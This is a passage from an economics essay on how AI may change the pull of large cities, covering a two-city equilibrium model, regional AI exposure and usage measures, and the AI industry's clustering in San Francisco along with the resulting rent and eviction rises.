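A city four times the size of its rival needs a boost of about 0.014 to offset a fall of 0.01 in g, and a city a hundred times the size of its rival needs 0.046. The largest cities therefore have the most to lose if nearness becomes less valuable.

Some of Anthropic's engineers produce five times as much code as before, but such gains count toward the 1.4 percent increase only if they are larger in one city than in the other. If AI doubled everyone's output in both cities, the ratio would stay at 4.

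Also, only part of the benefit of a skilled workforce would strengthen a city's pull. In the earlier example, AI gave the more skilled city a cost advantage of about 2 percent, which would be more than enough if all of it went into local pay. But employers everywhere would compete for the newly productive skilled workers, so some of the gain would raise their pay in both cities and give them no reason to move. Spillovers between skilled workers could make up the difference, so the uncertainty about their size matters a lot.

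### What the calculation leaves out

The population changes in the table are too large to take literally, because they depend on people moving to another city for a tiny improvement in pay. Most people have families, friends or houses that keep them where they are. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues set their model so that a 1 percent rise in a city's real wages increases its employment by 1.36 percent on average.

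The illustration can include the same reluctance by adding 1/1.36, or about 0.74, to the denominator and assuming people like Big enough to keep the starting ratio at 4. Reducing g to 0.04 then lowers the ratio only to 3.93, and widening the productivity gap by 0.01 raises it only to 4.05. Both changes together lower it to 3.98. The break-even point is still about 0.014, so attachment to places affects how much the cities change but not which effect is stronger.

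A bigger omission is the differences between workers. AI could draw skilled people to a city while others leave, and the city's total population would not show either movement. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues find that similar sorting would be efficient. They calculate that adding a skilled worker to a city is worth about $56,000 a year more than her wage, because she makes her skilled neighbours more productive and nobody pays her for it. In their model, if a government set taxes and transfers to benefit skilled and other workers equally, the skilled share of San Jose's workforce would rise from 51 to 91 percent. Large cities would generally lose population, though, as other workers moved to smaller places, each receiving a transfer of about $17,000.

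The illustration also assumes that people live where they work, which remote work has made less true. It treats g and A as separate, although a successful industry can be both a cause and a result of the city's size. If AI companies gather in one city because the first few did, the city's advantage may start as an accident of A and later look like a higher g.

### Why housing matters as much as AI

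In the two-city formula, g appears only in the difference d − g, so raising d from 0.08 to 0.09 reduces the size ratio from 4 to 2.83, just as cutting g to 0.04 does. If AI reduced g by 0.01 and a planning reform in Big made it easier to build homes, so that d fell to 0.07, the ratio would not change. Stricter building rules would raise d instead, and could double AI's effect on the city's size.

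Setting d at 0.08 is a rough choice. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues estimate that property prices rise with city size at a rate of 0.131. If households spend a third of their income on housing, that adds about 0.04 to d. Long commutes, crowding and more expensive local services would have to add the other 0.04. The true figure also differs between cities, since builders can add homes much more cheaply in Houston than in San Francisco.

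When d is high, a productivity boost mostly raises rents. If d were 0.12 rather than 0.08 and Big started at the same size, the same 0.01 increase in its productivity gap would raise the size ratio from 4 to about 4.6 instead of 5.58.

Expensive housing also changes who stays. Housing productivity has grown slowly in skilled cities since 1980, which Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues link to building restrictions. The slow growth raised prices there and left those cities with a more skilled mix of residents. In a VoxEU article, they explain that the restrictions made it harder for other workers to remain in large cities. The concentration of skilled workers resembled the one that is optimal in their model, but it reduced welfare because high housing costs had caused it.

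Housing also affects how economists should test Goff's forecast for 2035. In the two-city model, people move until the pay gap between the cities matches the gap in living costs. The measured exponent relating pay to city size therefore always equals d, whatever happens to g. If AI cut g to 0.04, people would leave Big until its smaller pay advantage again matched its higher living costs, and the measured exponent would still be 0.08. In reality, people move more slowly and less willingly, so the exponent would probably fall for a while, but Goff's test could still miss a lasting drop in g.

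## Which places are most exposed to AI, and which use it most?

The two-city calculation assumed that AI would favour the larger city's industries. Whether it favours a real city depends first on what people there do for a living, which researchers summarise in exposure scores, and then on whether they use AI. These two measures rank cities differently. San Francisco is near the top of American exposure rankings, but in a business survey from autumn 2026 it was near the middle of large metropolitan areas for the share of firms using AI.

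### How an exposure score is built

Researchers list the tasks that make up each occupation, rate how much AI could help with each task, and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. They then weight the scores by local employment:

Local exposure = Σ (occupation's share of local jobs × occupation's score)

Suppose there are only three occupations. AI could do or speed up 60 percent of an accountant's tasks, 30 percent of a shop assistant's and 10 percent of a machinist's. In an office town, 40 percent of workers are accountants, 40 percent are shop assistants and 20 percent are machinists, so the town's exposure is 24 + 12 + 2 = 38 percent. In a factory town, 10 percent are accountants, 40 percent are shop assistants and 50 percent are machinists, so its exposure is 6 + 12 + 5 = 23 percent.

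Many studies count workers instead of averaging tasks. They pick a threshold, such as half of a job's tasks, and report the share of workers whose jobs reach it. The same two towns then look quite different:

| Measure | Office town (%) | Factory town (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks exposed | 38 | 23 |
| Workers with at least half of their tasks exposed | 40 | 10 |
| Workers with at least a fifth of their tasks exposed | 80 | 50 |

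The office town's average exposure is about 1.7 times the factory town's, and its share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is four times as high. That share can also jump when a job reaches the threshold. If better software raised the shop assistant's score from 30 to 50 percent, average exposure would rise by 8 points in each town, but that share would go from 40 to 80 percent in the office town and from 10 to 50 percent in the factory town.

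The method gives every accountant the same score, even though one in Manhattan may spend her week on mergers while one in a small town fills in tax returns. This is a serious limit for studying cities, because exposure maps can show which cities have many workers whom AI could affect, but not whether those workers would get more out of AI by staying in the city.

### From factory towns to office cities

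The best-known American map is in Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ*, published in February 2025. It combines ratings from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with federal data on local jobs in 738 occupations. Generative AI could affect half or more of the tasks of 43 percent of workers in San Jose, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington also rank high, and Toledo and Fort Wayne rank low. (Brookings describes these figures as counts of workers, but its note on method describes an average of ratings weighted by employment. As the two towns show, these are different things, so the percentages are safer as a ranking than as a headcount.)

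Earlier automation had the opposite pattern. Robots and older software mostly took over routine work, and Brookings' previous maps showed the most disruption in small towns in the South and the industrial Midwest.

*Beyond automation* (2024), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows the same reversal outside the United States. For earlier technologies, the OECD relied on experts who judged which skills machines could replace at the end of 2021. About 12 percent of workers were in jobs at high risk, and regional shares ranged from under 1 percent in Greater London to almost 29 percent in La Guajira, Colombia. In 22 of the 28 countries with data for several regions, the capital's region had the lowest share. For generative AI, the OECD counted workers who could do at least a fifth of their tasks in half the time with its help. They made up 32 percent of workers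 in urban areas and 21 percent elsewhere.

Eeckhout and colleagues found that computers had already replaced some of the clerks in expensive cities, so the reversal is less complete than it appears from these figures. Generative AI can also do much of the work of the lawyers, analysts and programmers who kept their urban wage premium.

Exposure also depends less on city size than the contrast between London and La Guajira suggests. In Brookings' data, exposure averages 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent outside them, while San Jose and Las Vegas, both large metropolitan areas, differ by 12 points. Within California, exposure ranges from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose, to 26.7 percent in rural Mono County.

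Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas by the share of skills in a typical local job advertisement that generative AI could largely transform. It used advertisements from the year to May 2026.

| Metropolitan area | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| San Jose | 59 |
| Seattle | 57 |
| Washington | 54 |
| San Francisco | 53 |
| Austin | 52 |
| Los Angeles | about 50 |
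| Lexington Park, Maryland | about 50 |
| New York | about 49 |
| Huntsville, Alabama | about 49 |
| Average of all 386 areas | about 44 |
| Gettysburg, Pennsylvania | about 40 |

Lexington Park has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville has a large aerospace industry. Both are small places with many engineers, and they score about as high as New York on AI exposure. In the two-city calculation, differences in exposure therefore come mostly from A, a city's particular industries and skills, and much less from g, the gain that comes from size. AI could greatly raise output in exposed jobs and still leave many large cities no better placed than a smaller city whose employers have many of those jobs.

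Both rankings describe what AI could do. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings study from June, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) instead scored each occupation by the tasks people already bring to Claude. They counted tasks that Claude completes with little human input twice as heavily as tasks people work through with it, then weighted the scores by each county's jobs. Manhattan, San Francisco, Santa Clara County and the Seattle area again ranked near the top, along with Minneapolis and two counties near Denver. Nevada ranked last among the states.

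The scores in this county study are much lower, at 14 to 19 percent in the hundred most exposed counties, because AI currently does far less than it could. Although the data come from real use, the study does not measure how much each county's residents use AI. A programmer in Nevada gets the same score as one in Seattle, even if the one in Nevada has never used Claude. The agreement among the three American rankings is therefore unsurprising, since all of them depend mainly on the local mix of jobs.

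Muro and colleagues, who were mainly interested in elections, found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Those 62 had three quarters of the group's population. They attribute this to where occupations are located, not to people's views of AI, but they expect anxiety about AI to be a bigger political issue in such places.

### Two very different figures for London

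*London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O Reilly, 2026) summarises research by GLA Economics, the economics unit of London's city government. It reports that at least 46 percent of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, are in jobs where generative AI could automate some of the tasks, compared with 38 percent across the United Kingdom. GLA Economics (2026) found no British region more exposed than London.

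In July 2026, newspapers reported a much higher figure from a new OECD report. HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market* put London's exposure at 77 percent, the highest of any region the OECD covered, compared with about 16 percent in Guerrero, Mexico. City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* rounded the figure to "nearly four in five" and said the data were from 2022.

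The chapter behind these stories, by Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, gives a range from about 16 percent of workers in some regions to more than 70 percent in others. It counts workers in occupations where generative AI could automate or assist with more than half of the tasks, so City AM's "jobs cull" is a misreading. According to the chart's note, the British data are from 2023, and the estimates come from the OECD's 2024 report and are based on what ChatGPT 3.5 could do. The figure was therefore two years old when it made the news, and the system it assessed was far weaker than those Londoners were using by then.

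The OECD's figure is much higher than that of GLA Economics because the two differ on what counts as affecting a task. This outweighs the OECD's stricter threshold, which requires AI to affect more than half of a job's tasks, while GLA Economics requires only a share. GLA Economics uses a scale from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that rates whether current generative AI could automate a task. The OECD includes tasks that a person could do in half the time with AI's help, and its higher estimates also include help from software that firms had yet to build or connect to their systems. In its 2024 report, about a quarter of workers across the OECD were exposed at the time, meaning that AI could affect at least one-fifth of their tasks. The OECD expected this share to rise to more than 70 percent as the software arrived, with almost 40 percent of workers having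 at least half of their tasks exposed.

GLA Economics also divides exposed jobs into four levels. About 6 percent of London's workers are at the highest level, where AI could automate most tasks, and another 14 percent are at the next. The share of London's workers in highly exposed jobs is therefore either about a fifth or more than three quarters, depending on the definition.

For the same reason, London's 46 percent and San Jose's 43 percent do not show that the two cities are about equally exposed. The studies used different raters, task lists and standards. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. London is about a fifth more exposed than the United Kingdom as a whole by GLA Economics' measure, and San Jose is much more exposed than Las Vegas by both Brookings' and Indeed's.

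Most of these ratings are also out of date. Those Brookings used date from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work on their own, so they probably understate exposure. The rankings should stay accurate for longer, provided AI continues to do mostly office work. If it also becomes good at physical work, exposure will vary less from place to place. Dwan-O Reilly gives transport as an example of an industry whose exposure is low today but could rise quickly as computer vision and robots improve.

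Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, an index meant to forecast job losses, also ranks large innovation hubs among the places most at risk.

### How evenly Americans use Claude

Companies that run AI systems can see roughly where their users are. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, based on samples of a million conversations on its Claude.ai website and app. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, its January report, compares places using an index:

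Usage index = place's share of Claude use / place's share of working-age people

An index of 1 means a place's share of Claude use equals its share of working-age people. Denmark's index is 2.1, so Danes use Claude about twice as much as the average working-age person worldwide. Within the United States, the five states with the most use had 50 percent of the total in November 2025 but only 38 percent of working-age people, which gives them a combined index of about 1.3.

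The share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between states in use per person. A state where that share is 1 percent larger has about 0.36 percent more use per person. Washington, DC, Virginia and Washington state rank high for this reason. Exposure and adoption therefore match fairly well across states, partly by definition, because both depend on how many people do the kind of work Claude is good at.

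Anthropic also found that the states were quickly becoming more alike. It measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state has the same use per head and approaches 1 when a single state has all of it. The coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. To estimate how long full convergence might take, Anthropic used a simple model in which each state's index moves towards 1 every quarter:

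Index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

If β is 1, the gap stays the same, and the smaller β is, the faster the gap closes. The simplest estimate of β was 0.77. At that rate, a state that starts with an index of 2 would fall to about 1.7 after three months, 1.3 after a year and 1.1 after two years. About 90 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms, would close in a little over two years.

That estimate probably overstates the speed of convergence, because the index comes from a sample. If Vermont's August sample included unusually heavy users by chance, its index would drop in November even if nobody had changed their habits, and the drop would look like convergence. To reduce this problem, Anthropic used only the part of each state's August index that the state's mix of jobs could predict. This gave a β of 0.86 to 0.89 and convergence in four to five years, which is why the published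 range is two to five years. But one of the two corrected estimates was too imprecise to rule out no convergence at all.

With another three months of data, Anthropic (2026) estimated in its March report, *Learning curves*, that convergence would take longer, five to nine years. At the slow end, a state with an index of 2 would fall only to about 1.7 after a year. The gap had continued to narrow, though. The top five states' share of the sum of use per head across all states fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026. If every state were equal, that share would be about 10 percent.

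AI use became more uneven across countries between the two reports, with the top 20 countries' share of use per head rising from 45 to 48 percent. Income matters much more between countries than between American states, and a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head has about 0.7 percent more use per head. A firm in a small American town may therefore catch up with one in New York while a firm in Lagos falls further behind both.

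Even nine years would be quick by historical standards. Anthropic contrasts its estimate with the finding by Kalyani and colleagues that new technologies take around 50 years to spread across the United States. But that finding is about jobs that involve a technology, while Anthropic's usage index counts conversations. Anyone with an internet connection can start a conversation with Claude, but a job in AI requires an employer who is nearby or willing to hire remotely. The best-paid AI jobs could stay concentrated for decades after AI use has evened out.

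### Could the convergence be an illusion?

Some of the narrowing may come from programmers changing tools. The geographic figures cover Claude.ai, but coding has been moving to Claude Code, and Anthropic counts much of that traffic separately. The share of Claude.ai conversations involving computing tasks fell by 18 percent between August 2025 and February 2026. If programmers in Washington state switched to Claude Code, the state's index would fall even if its residents were using more AI. Since computing jobs explain most of the differences between states, this could account for a good part of the convergence. Anthropic's reports do not separate the change of tools from a real narrowing in AI use.

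Personal conversations also rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total between November and February, with more questions about sports results, products to buy and home repairs. The index counts a request for a football score in Mississippi the same as a request for help valuing a company in Manhattan, although only the second is likely to affect what a city produces.

Claude's users are also unusual. In a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4 percent of American workers. Among respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude, only 12 percent were women. If Claude started with programmers and is now reaching everyone else, its use would spread geographically even if total AI use had long been evenly distributed, because the new users could already have been using ChatGPT.

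The other difficulty is that state figures hide differences within a state. Suppose half of a state's people live in a city with an index of 1.5 and the other half live in towns with an index of 0.5. The state's index is 1, and it would still be 1 if all the use moved to the city. Anthropic's figures for California, for example, can't show whether AI use in San Francisco and Bakersfield is converging.

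### Why Denver beats New York

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses from a sample of about 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it* (Wink, 2026) reported the results for the largest metropolitan areas in November.

| Area | Businesses using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| Denver | about 36 |
| Phoenix | about 36 |
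| Washington | 34.8 |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 33.3 |
| Baltimore | 30.6 |
| Philadelphia | 26.9 |
| United States | 24.6 |

San Francisco was in the middle of the ranking, and New York and Los Angeles were near the bottom. The national figure had been 17.2 percent ten months earlier. Use had risen in 22 of the 24 large areas with earlier data and fallen in the other two, St. Louis and Riverside, California.

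The results for Denver and Phoenix are less surprising given how exposed their areas are to AI. Muro and colleagues rank Arizona among the 15 most exposed states, and two of their most exposed counties are in or near the Denver area. The results also don't seem to be a fluke of one survey round, because O'Bannon (2026), in *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*, found the same places ahead in the first half of the year.

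New York can rank low despite its high exposure because the survey counts businesses, not workers. If a city's only businesses are a bank with 900 staff that uses AI and nine cafés with ten staff each that don't, only 10 percent of its businesses use AI, but 91 percent of its workers are employed by one that does. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that larger firms are heavier users, and New York has many restaurants and corner shops alongside its banks. The survey also counts a café owner who asked a chatbot to write a menu last week the same as a software company whose agents run all night.

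Wink's title goes further than the data. The survey shows where AI use is most widespread among businesses, but New York or San Francisco could still have the most AI use per worker. The survey is good evidence for the narrower claim that firms can start using AI without being near the companies that build it.

Comparisons over time also need care because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, measured use was 20 percent in early 2026, double the rate under the old question. The rise that Wink reports came after this change, so it should be mostly real.

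AI use is at a similar level in Britain, where Dwan-O Reilly reports that 26 to 35 percent of workers and businesses used it, depending on the survey, nearly twice the share two years before. London stands out more in hiring. By the end of March 2026, employers asked for AI skills in 7 percent of the city's online job advertisements.

### When distance from researchers mattered

Before chatbots, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it. *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (Jennifer Hunt, Iain Cockburn and James Bessen, 2024) identifies the places that produced the most AI research before 2007, then tracks online job advertisements across American commuting zones from 2007 to 2019. The share of advertisements listing AI skills grew 17 percent less in a zone 125 miles farther from the nearest of these research centres.

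Distance from places that published AI papers, rather than from places that patented AI inventions, accounted for the effect. This suggests that firms benefited from being near people who understood the research, some of whom they could presumably hire. About a fifth of the effect came from state borders between a zone and its nearest research centre, possibly because people are less likely to take their knowledge to a job in another state.

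A shop in Phoenix that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need a researcher nearby, so distance should matter much less for the kind of use the Census Bureau counts. It may still matter for the minority of firms that want AI tailored to their own work, because the people who tailor it are the kind of workers whose job advertisements Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen tracked.

### Equal use without equal gains

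Even if every city used AI equally, some could get more from it. Anthropic's March report compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, partly because those users brought different tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points, or 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use.

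Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. People who got poor results may also have quit before six months, which would make the remaining group look more skilled than it was. Anthropic thinks people probably do learn by using Claude, but it can't rule out that early users were more technical to begin with.

If practice explains the gap, places that adopted AI early have a fairly small lead of 4 points, which should shrink as everyone else gains experience. If early users were more able from the start, the gap will last. This would favour cities such as San Jose and Washington, but only because skilled workers live there.

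A third possibility is that people may learn to use AI partly from one another, for instance by watching how a colleague sets up her agents or hearing at a party which tasks agents tend to get wrong. This would directly strengthen the pull of cities, because the skill would spread through local contacts as other knowledge does, and a newcomer to San Francisco would become a better user than she would have in Boise. Anthropic's comparison can't test this, because it records how long people have used Claude but not whom they learned from.

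## Why has the AI industry gathered in San Francisco, and who receives the gains?

Businesses in Denver are more likely to use AI than businesses in San Francisco, but most of the companies that develop the leading American models are in or near San Francisco. Companies can make a technology in one place and sell it everywhere, as Detroit's carmakers once did. AI could therefore help firms in small towns catch up while making San Francisco richer and more expensive.

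### How concentrated the industry is

VTS, which sells leasing software to landlords, tracks demand for office space in 17 American markets. In July 2026, Moreira's *AI Office Demand Report* found that AI companies accounted for 46 percent of the floor area that technology companies wanted. San Francisco, Silicon Valley and New York accounted for 63 percent of the floor area that AI companies wanted.

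| Area | Space AI companies wanted (million sq ft) | Share of total (%) | Typical tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 5.0 | 30 | Developers of large AI models |
| Silicon Valley | 2.8 | 17 | Chip and hardware companies |
| New York | 2.7 | 16 | Sellers of AI tools to banks, law firms and media |
| Austin | 1.2 | 7 | Established technology companies |
| Northern Virginia | 1.0 | 6 | Defence and intelligence contractors |
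| Washington | 0.7 | 4 | Defence contractors and consultancies |
| Boston and Los Angeles together | 0.6 | 3 | Specialised firms, including robotics |
| Seattle | 0.3 | 2 | Companies from other cities |

These are searches, and some will never become leases. VTS also benefits when landlords are optimistic, though its software handles more than 60 percent of the country's best office space, according to *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026). The VTS report's widely repeated claim that a single San Francisco district accounts for a quarter of all AI demand looks wrong, because demand in that district and the next one on its list would then exceed demand in the whole city.

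Office leases are similarly concentrated. The Bay Area had 53 of the 100 largest office leases that American technology companies signed in the year to March 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Tech tenants are leasing bigger offices in fewer markets* (2026). The top 100 leases were in 14 markets, down from 21 a year earlier.

Anthropic accounts for a noticeable part of this growth. In 2023 it had 160 employees in about 17,000 square feet. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 it had roughly 5,300 employees, up from 940 at the end of 2024, and nearly a million square feet in San Francisco. Not all of these employees are in the city. *Anthropic signs lease for entire 27 story downtown tower* (SFist, 2026) reports that in January about 1,300 of its 2,500 employees were local. Some of the space is for future staff,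 since Anthropic will move into its new headquarters in stages during 2027. OpenAI has more than a million square feet in the city.

The AI industry looks less concentrated by a broader measure. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) sorts 195 metropolitan areas into six tiers, using 14 measures of their skilled workers, research and business use of AI. Only San Francisco and San Jose are in the top tier, but 28 areas in the second are strong in all three. The Bay Area had 13 percent of American job advertisements for AI work, far below San Francisco and Silicon Valley's 47 percent share of AI office demand in the VTS data. The gap makes sense because the advertisements can include jobs at employers that VTS would not count as AI companies, such as a Cleveland hospital hiring a machine-learning engineer.

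Brookings reported in 2025 that AI work was beginning to spread to more places. Egan (2026), San Francisco's chief economist, concluded that the American AI industry seemed more concentrated in the city than the tech industry had been in the 2010s. Both can be right if employers in many places are each hiring a few AI specialists while companies whose main product is AI cluster in San Francisco.

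### Why the companies want to be near one another

Specialised workers are the most obvious attraction. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) reports nearly 99,000 people with AI skills in the Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in the New York area. The matching advantage is extreme here because very few employers need someone who has trained a huge AI model, and several of them are within a few miles of one another in San Francisco. A researcher can change jobs without moving, and a company that has just raised money can hire a whole team in weeks.

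San Francisco's AI companies are also close to investors. At an April event reported by Mission Local (2026), Egan said that San Francisco companies had received 60 percent of US venture capital investment in AI over the previous three years. Investors like to meet founders and sit on their boards, which gives founders a reason to be nearby. But investors would also send money to San Francisco if the best companies were there for some other reason. A few enormous deals also dominate the totals. Kaufman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together took more than half of California's venture capital in 2026.

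New companies also tend to start where their founders already work. A founder who stays in town can recruit former colleagues without asking them to move. CoStar News' *How Anthropic is growing its office empire in downtown San Francisco* (2026) reports that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, co-founded Sierra, a maker of AI agents that was about to lease some 300,000 square feet in the city. California law helps by voiding most agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a rival.

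This last cause could create a cluster even if working near rivals made nobody more productive. For example, if OpenAI had started in Seattle, Anthropic might well be there too.

The collapse in office work after 2020 also helped by leaving room for new companies. Anthropic's headquarters used to belong to the messaging company Slack. Slack's new owner, Salesforce, put the building up for sublease when many other offices were also available to sublease. Anthropic moved in during 2023 and could later add floors in neighbouring buildings. If the city's offices had been full, a company growing that fast might have had to split its staff between distant sites.

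Large employers can also revive a quiet downtown by bringing many people back at once. Across the United States, demand for offices rose 13 percent in the year to early 2026, while office jobs fell 0.5 percent. Building Design+Construction's *Office demand reaches highest post-pandemic level in the first quarter of 2026* suggests employers had become stricter about attendance.

Other AI clusters have formed around customers and suppliers. Moreira attributes San Jose's to the chip industry, Washington's to military contracts, and New York's to the banks, law firms and media companies that buy AI tools. Within the Bay Area, the location of the first big companies evidently affects where growth spreads. Earlier booms started with companies such as Google and Apple in Silicon Valley and moved north into San Francisco, but this one started in the city and is moving south, according to Neely (2026)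 in *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south*.

Companies with unlimited access to the best AI still pay to be near one another. If AI had replaced most of what people learn from colleagues and rivals, these companies should have been the first to notice, and they could save money by moving to Sacramento. But rent is a small expense for them. At $80 a square foot and 200 square feet per person, a desk costs $16,000 a year, which is about 3% of pay for an employee earning $500,000 but more than a quarter for an insurance clerk earning $60,000. The AI companies' behaviour is therefore good evidence that being nearby still helps frontier research, but weak evidence about ordinary office work.

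### Full offices and few new jobs

The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, but CBRE found that the region's total technology workforce had shrunk by 6 percent since 2022. *New York City's Tech Labor Market Has Surpassed San Francisco* (Davis, 2026) reports that New York's technology workforce grew by 8.4 percent between 2022 and 2025 and overtook San Francisco's. PNC's *Regional Economics Analysis* (2026) reports that San Francisco has lost nearly 50,000 jobs since 2022, almost all in technology, and that wages there fell by 3.2 percent in 2025.

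In the 2010s, growth in technology brought other jobs with it. From May 2010 to the end of 2019, San Francisco's technology employment rose by 90 percent and its employment in finance and professional services by 26 percent. Egan finds that the AI boom has not yet produced such broad growth, though it had begun to spread by summer 2026. There are some early signs of this spread in the VTS data, where professional firms' demand for San Francisco offices rose by a third in a year. Lawyers' demand fell by half, however. Moreira thinks this is mostly a return to normal after a busy 2024, but that AI doing legal work may also have had some effect.

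In May, the San Francisco Controller's Office reported in *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) that information-sector jobs were growing again and that the city might have reached a turning point. But by the third quarter, the office described "a fairly tepid jobs picture" alongside a recovering downtown.

Even the size of the office recovery depends on whose figures one uses.

| Data firm | Period | Vacancy (%) | Change |
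|---|---|---|---|
| CoStar | November 2026 | under 20 | down from a peak above 30 |
| Yardi | November 2026 | 26.8 | up 0.6 points in a year |
| Colliers | August 2026 | 28 | down from a peak of 31 |
| CBRE | Second quarter 2026 | 29.7 | down 5 points in a year |

Kaufman, who reports the first two figures, notes that the firms count different sets of buildings. The Colliers figure comes from Brinklow's *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing* (2026), and the CBRE figure from The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). Kaufman's explanation is that AI companies have filled the best buildings on a few blocks while older offices elsewhere sit empty. AI companies accounted for 82 percent of the net increase in occupied office space in 2025, according to GlobeSt's *Anthropic signs for 484K SF at Blackstone JV San Francisco buildings*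 (2026).

### Rents, house prices and evictions

Housing responded much more strongly than jobs. San Francisco's median rent rose 25.6 percent in the year to September 2026, faster than in any other large American city, according to the San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*. Much of the rise was very recent, with asking rents up 14 percent between March and July (San Francisco Controller's Office, *Status of the San Francisco Economy*, 2026). By September, a typical one-bedroom flat rented for more than $4,000 a month.

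The median price of a single-family house reached $2.39 million in October, 29 percent more than a year earlier. That figure probably overstates the rise for any particular house, because the median also rises when expensive homes make up more of the sales, and a record 40 homes sold for over $5 million that month. The property site Zillow put the annual rise at more than 10 percent during the summer, while prices across California were falling.

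The surge in rents mostly affects people who have to move. Landlords may raise the rent on a rent-controlled flat by only 1.6 percent this year, plus any increases they did not use in earlier years, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *Learn about rent increases in San Francisco* (2026). Suppose a tenant pays $2,500 for a flat that would now rent for $4,000. The landlord can add $40 a month if she stays and $1,500 if she leaves, so he has a strong reason to look for grounds to evict her.

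Landlords filed 1,488 eviction notices with the city in the year to February 2026, up 44 percent from 1,033 the year before. Notices for breaking the terms of a lease more than doubled, from 151 to 331, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026). These figures leave out most evictions for unpaid rent, which landlords don't have to report, and a notice doesn't always lead to an eviction. The figures also end before the steepest rise in rents, so that rise can't have caused the increase in notices.

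Other counts rose in 2025 and then levelled off. The Frisc's *SF evictions are up no matter who you ask* (2026) reports that sheriff's deputies physically removed tenants 924 times in 2025, up from 819, and 436 times in the first half of 2026. Landlords were filing eviction lawsuits at about the same pace as the year before. Eviction notices were also well below the 2,173 filed in 2016, during the previous technology boom. However, many tenants leave before anyone counts them, and landlords had filed over 1,000 notices in 2026 by September.

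On September 10, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a rent emergency and announced six proposed laws and more than $30 million in spending (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Mayor Declares Rent Emergency, Announces Several Tenant Protection Proposals*). One proposal would stop landlords from evicting people who owe less than about a month's rent. Another would limit catch-up rent increases to 10 percent a year, and new money would pay for lawyers for about 400 more households. Meg Heisler of the Anti-Displacement Coalition told Mission Local (2026) that the package was incomplete because many tenants leave before their cases reach court, often after landlords press them to accept a payment. Lurie signed some of the protections into law in October, but city legislators were still considering the 10 percent limit in November.

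### New demand and scarce housing

A simple formula can separate the effect of the boom from the effect of the housing shortage:

Percentage rise in rents = extra demand / (s + d)

The extra demand is the percentage by which people would want more housing if rents stayed the same. When rents rise by 1 percent, the supply of homes grows by s percent and people cut back on housing by d percent, for example by sharing a flat. Suppose extra demand is 5 percent and d is 0.5. If builders respond readily, with s at 1, rents and the number of homes both rise 3.3 percent. If s is 0.1, rents rise 8.3 percent and the number of homes rises only 0.8 percent.

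San Francisco resembles the second city. In 2024 it authorised the fewest new homes since 2010, and by June 2026 only 2.2 percent of its flats were vacant and available to rent, compared with 3.4 percent in New York and 4.1 percent in San Jose. But homes were already scarce in 2025, when asking rents were still below their 2019 level after inflation, according to an earlier edition of the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026). The shortage therefore explains the size of the later jump in rents, but its timing is explained by new demand. The head of the city's Rent Board told The Frisc that many flats had been empty since the pandemic and were now filling up. Newcomers had to outbid other people for housing once those flats were taken.

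Employment grew too little for an influx of workers to explain the extra demand for housing. More of it probably came from people who had become much richer. According to Kaufman, some AI employees borrow against their shares to make cash offers for houses, and *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (Ludden, 2026) describes bidding wars for rented homes. In a city that builds little housing, spatial equilibrium theory predicts that extra demand will raise rents without adding many residents.

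### Where a dollar of gain goes

Suppose a bookkeeping firm in Phoenix pays $100 a month for an AI tool that saves it $300 of work. The firm gains $200, none of which goes to San Francisco. If its competitors buy the same tool and they all cut their fees, the gain passes to their clients. Customers like these could receive most of the benefit from AI, wherever they live.

The AI company spends part of the $100 on computing, which pays for chips, electricity and buildings elsewhere. Another part goes to its staff, and any profit goes to shareholders. Venture capital funds invest money for pension schemes and university endowments across the country and abroad, so many of the eventual owners live far from California. The main exception is employees who hold shares, which is why a company can raise local house prices before it makes a profit.

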